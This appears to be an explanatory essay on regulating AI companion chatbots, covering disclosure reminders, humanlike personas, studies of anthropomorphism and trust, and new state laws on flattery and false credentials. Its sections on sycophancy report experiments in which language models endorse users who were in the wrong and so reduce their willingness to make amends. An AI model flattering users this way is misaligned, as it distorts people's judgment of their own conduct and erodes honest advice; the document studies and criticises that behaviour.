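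Frequent notices are also easy to ignore. A teenager in Washington who talks to a companion for five hours every Saturday would see about 260 of them a year, counting one at the start of each session. If they are all the same, the teenager will probably stop noticing them, as people do with security warnings. Hawaii's alternative, a permanent disclaimer on the screen, doesn't suddenly interrupt users but probably fades from attention even faster.

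A reminder could instead depend on what the user says. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) let companies choose how to tell minors that they were talking to an AI. They could use a permanent disclaimer, give notices at the start and every three hours, or answer when a minor asked whether the chatbot was human or sentient. An answer reaches people when they want to know, but a child who is sure the companion is a person won't ask. The bill's reference to sentience also covers the belief that a chatbot is sentient, which New York's notice doesn't address.

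A chatbot could notice other signs of confusion. If a child writes that their parents have agreed to let it come to dinner, it should explain that it is a computer program and can't come. An adult who writes, "You're the only one I have," probably isn't confused about what the chatbot is. A blunt "I'm not human" could sound like a rejection, and it would be kinder and more useful to respond to the loneliness and ask whether there is someone the adult used to be close to.

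An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders during conversations, but also argues that a chatbot should change its behaviour when there are signs of danger, for example by no longer mirroring delusions and by directing the user to human support. All twelve state laws already require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. For these users, a phone number and encouragement to call it matter far more than a reminder that the chatbot is not human, because they give the person someone else to talk to.

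Responsive reminders have drawbacks too. The software will miss some confused users and misclassify others, and a company that profits from long conversations has a reason to make the reminders rare. A regulator would find that much harder to detect than a missing three-hourly notice. Lawmakers could keep a clear notice at the start for everyone, require a truthful answer whenever someone asks, and let companies replace the timed reminders only if they publish a trial showing that their alternative works at least as well.

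## Changing the assistant's persona

If an AI companion's warmth, human name or claimed role leads users to believe it's human, a company could change those features instead of contradicting them with a reminder every few hours. Users see the persona in every reply, so changing it would reach people who ignore banners. But this helps only if a humanlike persona makes people trust an assistant too much and a plainer one doesn't. Experiments partly support this. An assistant's habit of agreeing with its users seems to do more harm than its friendly tone, and a company can change the tone without changing that habit.

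### A human name, emojis and small talk

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o in their own language on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Almost 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

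The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). The rating question may have prompted people to consider consciousness, so 75% probably overstates how many would have thought of it themselves.

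The second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied two factors. "Design characteristics" covered how the chatbot looked and wrote. The humanlike version had a human emoji and the name Alex or a local equivalent, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral answers. "Conversational sociability" covered how the chatbot related to the person. The sociable version expressed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted to the person's style. The less sociable version kept to facts and the task. Each participant talked to a chatbot with one of the four combinations of these traits.

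People rated the chatbot with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the chatbot with neither. Each feature alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write that the design raised anthropomorphism in all the countries they sampled, but the increase in the humanlike rating was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The increase was also smaller than the differences between countries in the first study. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot 3.98 on average, and people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29.

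The researchers measured trust as behaviour by having people play a game for money. Each person started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot could return some of them. Someone who sent 40 points kept 60 and hoped to get back a fair share of the 120. People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly overall either.

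This is good evidence that giving a chatbot a name and a warm manner doesn't make people careless with money after a chat about cooking. But the researchers had told everyone that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, so its friendliness had to overcome a disclosed conflict of interest with the player. Real users are rarely told about such conflicts, and they might respond more to a friendly manner, especially when they are asking about a divorce or an illness.

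The same design did lead people to write more messages. A company that profits from long conversations therefore has a reason to keep the emojis and follow-up questions even if they don't affect trust.

Results also differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased people's stated trust in the chatbot, their wish to use it again and their sense that it would make a good friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had a human name and an informal style but no added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more sensitive to inauthenticity, and conclude that rules on humanlike AI should account for culture.

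That conclusion goes further than the country results can support. Each version had about 100 users per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. Comparing three versions with the plainest chatbot on six outcomes in six countries also requires 108 tests, of which about five would look significant by chance alone. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. Still, a company that has tested a persona only on Americans knows little about how it will work in Japan.

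### Warmth, competence and the word "companion"

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied a chatbot's warmth separately from its competence. In their study, 115 people with an average age of 21 held more than 2,000 short exchanges with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, they set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the others, they varied two kinds of empathy, sharing the user's feelings and understanding their state of mind. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

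| What the researchers increased | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Understanding the user's state of mind | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. That is roughly what calibrated trust requires, since a capable chatbot deserves more trust than an incapable one. Warmth still raised trust by 0.6 points, which better answers couldn't explain. Nearly all of that gain came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth, so users trusted a very warm assistant hardly more than a moderately friendly one.

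The four-to-one ratio depends on how strongly the researchers varied each trait. Today's leading assistants differ much less in ability than a competent chatbot and one told to be incompetent. Each participant also encountered every combination of traits, which made the differences easy to notice, while someone who uses one assistant every day has little to compare it with.

Saying it shared the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. A company could therefore probably remove lines such as "I'm heartbroken for you" without losing much trust, as long as it kept the lines that show the assistant has understood the problem.

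People also form beliefs about assistants from what others say about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Among the 470 people in the first study, those who saw the companion video attributed more emotional and intellectual capacities to language models, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but did not trust the models' output more. The people who saw the tool video trusted it most, averaging 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the companion group.

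In a second study, 604 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as the AI about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video's only significant effect was that its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups.

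Believing that an assistant has thoughts and intentions therefore didn't make people rely more on its facts. The result for self-contradictory answers is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues made half of those answers correct, so rejecting them wouldn't by itself have improved anyone's score. In ordinary use, contradictions are probably a better sign of error. The study also covered only trivia, and believing that a chatbot has feelings could matter more when someone is deciding whether to confide in it.

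### Making the wording less human

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 ways to make a chatbot's text seem less human, drawn from earlier research and from 350 people's rewrites of chatbot replies. The changes include removing "I", "I think" and "happy to help", leaving out compliments and questions about the user's feelings, and adding statements such as "AI systems cannot vote".

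The researchers didn't test how the listed changes affect users. Of 11 earlier papers that suggested changes to a system's output, only five had tested whether the changes made the text seem less human. Those tests don't show whether people trust the text appropriately.

Some of the changes could make calibration worse. Participants deleted words like "maybe" because doubt seemed human to them, but hedges can help users decide which answers to check. They also removed opinions and corrected mistakes for the same reason. A reply with no doubt, no opinions and no "I" may read like a reference book, even when the answer is a guess. Other edits left human traits in place. One participant changed "I was a young teenager" to "I was a young AI", which still implies that the chatbot had a childhood.

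### When agreement looks like integrity

The woman who asks an assistant about a quarrel with her sister wants an independent opinion. A chatbot can mislead her about how independent its opinion is just by agreeing with her, even if it has no name and uses no emojis or affectionate language.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The tests date from 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so the current rate may be quite different.

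Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. Its instructions were to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified for half of them, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half.

| Measure | People who talked to the agreeable chatbot, compared with the critical one |
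|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 8% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The moral trust score comes closest to measuring loyalty. In the first version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' paper (2025), participants rated whether the chatbot was truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill. People want these qualities in a loyal adviser, and participants gave higher ratings to a chatbot that was set to side with them before they told their story. They often called it "objective" or "fair", but they used such words about as often for the critical chatbot, so they apparently couldn't tell from a conversation that either chatbot's verdict was fixed in advance.

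The researchers didn't ask whether the chatbot served the user or the company, so the experiment shows only that agreement can look like integrity and goodwill. It also compares an ally with a critic, so some of the gap in trust may come from people marking down a chatbot that condemned them. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

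In another of the experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them, in a warm, chatty style or a neutral one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Supportive replies raised moral trust less when the style was warm, though that difference was only just significant.

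Perhaps users discount agreement from a gushing, friendly assistant more readily than agreement from a neutral one, which sounds like a considered judgment. Consistent with this, a separate experiment with 801 people found that agreement had more influence on those who saw the adviser as objective. A company that removed its assistant's warmth but kept the agreement might therefore make the flattery more convincing.

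### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a disclosure could protect people. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same kind of agreeable chatbot. One group saw no warning, and the other three saw a banner throughout the conversation. The first banner identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

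The AI label again had no measurable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their belief in its objectivity and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they intended to make amends. People who saw a warning felt about as understood and cared for as those who saw none.

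Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection. The evidence is a little weaker than their title suggests. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting. In three of the four comparisons between a flattery warning and no banner, the margin of error included a benefit larger than that. A warning may therefore have helped slightly, but it is unlikely to have helped much. In the earlier experiment, how right people felt differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations between the agreeable and critical chatbots, judging by the published confidence interval. The largest benefit within the warnings' margin of error would close about a third of that gap.

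The wording may be part of the problem, because "may agree with you" describes a general tendency, and people readily accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. In the experiment on political persuasion, the card that roughly halved a chatbot's influence quoted the chatbot's instructions. This experiment didn't try the equivalent, which would be "The company has told this chatbot to treat your behaviour as justified". But when a model has learned to flatter from its training, there is no such instruction to quote.

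Changing what the assistant says about a quarrel looks more promising. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" persona and two sycophantic ones. People became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the ordinary assistant. This suggests that the conversations gave people something to reconsider, though some of the opinions they became less sure of may have been sound.

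However, participants liked the objective persona less than the ordinary assistant, with average trust of 3.73 versus 4.26 and satisfaction of 3.76 versus 4.41. A company that judged its assistant by customers' ratings would probably drop the persona that made people reconsider. Conversations with the objective persona were no shorter, but the study's participants couldn't switch to a more flattering product.

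### Which of the three beliefs researchers measured

Most of these studies measured something close to belief in the assistant's expertise, such as ratings of its competence or agreement with its factual answers. Only the trust game and the moral trust scores measured belief in its loyalty, and both did so indirectly. None of the studies reports whether people thought their chats were confidential. The nearest evidence comes from the interviews in which people mistook empathy for accountability and the experiment in which people answered a warm chatbot's personal questions more truthfully.

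Researchers could fill this gap with a simple experiment. They could have people talk to either a warm or a plain version of the same assistant, then ask them who can read the conversation and whose interests the assistant serves. Until then, nobody knows whether a plainer persona would correct the belief that most harmed people in court.

### Legal limits on flattery, feelings and credentials

Lawmakers haven't waited for that evidence. New York's governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that restricts the persona itself when the user is under 18, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. It also may not claim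 a personal or professional relationship with the minor, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy".

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it probably applies to general assistants as well as companions. It exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools that can't respond on other subjects, as well as systems that businesses use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

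A ban on flattery has the advantage of addressing the behaviour that warnings failed to counteract. But the law doesn't define flattery, so "Great question" or honest praise for a good essay might count. Regulators could use a test like the one with the Reddit posts and count how often a chatbot sides with people most others think are in the wrong. That would detect the harmful kind of agreement without penalising encouragement.

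Other parts of the law could make an assistant less useful to teenagers. The law bars it from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. This limits how well the assistant can imitate a friend who remembers everything, but it also means that if a girl mentions on Monday night that she has stopped eating, the assistant can't take that into account on Tuesday.

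According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington bans companion chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age, while several other states ban this only with minors. Several states also forbid companion chatbots to pose as mental health professionals, and at least eight more laws place similar limits on mental health chatbots. Colorado's restrictions also cover posing as other health care providers, dietitians or lawyers.

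These rules address the most obvious reason users might believe a chatbot has expertise, which is that it calls itself a therapist. They are easy to justify, since a false credential helps nobody, and easy to check. But the people who thought a general-purpose chatbot had a therapist's duties had mostly inferred this from its empathy. Users can still make that inference when a company complies with every ban on false credentials.

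California took a different approach in a law signed in September, according to Levy. Chatbot developers there must examine how their models could harm children, explain what they have done to prevent it, and have an independent auditor check their work. An auditor could measure sycophancy across thousands of conversations, which a parent or a teenager can't do.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that address many of the same issues for users of every age. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not flatter users or try to increase their engagement or reliance for its own sake. An operator can give it another name and personality, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. If a person relies on it for emotional support, it can provide this while caring that the person has other sources of help.

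The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, contained similar rules. Under these rules, the assistant shouldn't pretend to be human or agree with users just to please them, and should support users' ties to other people instead of encouraging emotional dependence.

Both companies' rules allow friendliness but treat flattery as a fault. This fits the finding that an assistant's tone hardly affected people's judgment of a conflict, while its agreement with them did. Friendliness and flattery may be hard to separate in training, though. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

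Published rules also describe what a company intends, but a model may behave differently. Companies have a commercial reason to tolerate the difference, since people were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues therefore want regulators to require sycophancy tests before a model is released. Published results would let users compare assistants on this one aspect of loyalty, as they already can on mathematics.

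### What a plainer assistant would cost

Warmth has uses unrelated to deception. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, people found the least warm chatbot less useful than a moderately warm one, even when the two were equally competent. Someone who finds an assistant curt may ignore good advice or leave before describing an important symptom. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76% of people said they preferred an even more humanlike chatbot. A company that ignores this preference may lose users to a less scrupulous competitor, although the preference doesn't show what is good for them.

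An assistant can avoid most of this drawback by staying friendly and changing what it says. It could write to the woman who quarrelled with her sister, "That sounds like a painful evening. Your sister may have felt that you had already made up your mind. What did she say when you told her?" This acknowledges her distress without saying she was right. The agreeable replies in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments were less likely to discuss the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to apologise. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest including several perspectives or asking questions before giving a verdict, though they haven't tested either.

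Adults in New York will also face age checks. A company may offer the restricted features only to users it has determined to be adults, and until the attorney general's rules are in force, it can't just accept a user's claim to be over 18. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must also delete the information afterwards, as LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

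These safeguards matter because an age check could otherwise link a verified identity to conversations that a court might later order the company to hand over. Some adults will refuse the check anyway, and a company could give them the version it has built for teenagers. That version wouldn't flatter them, but it also couldn't use what they had told it in earlier conversations.
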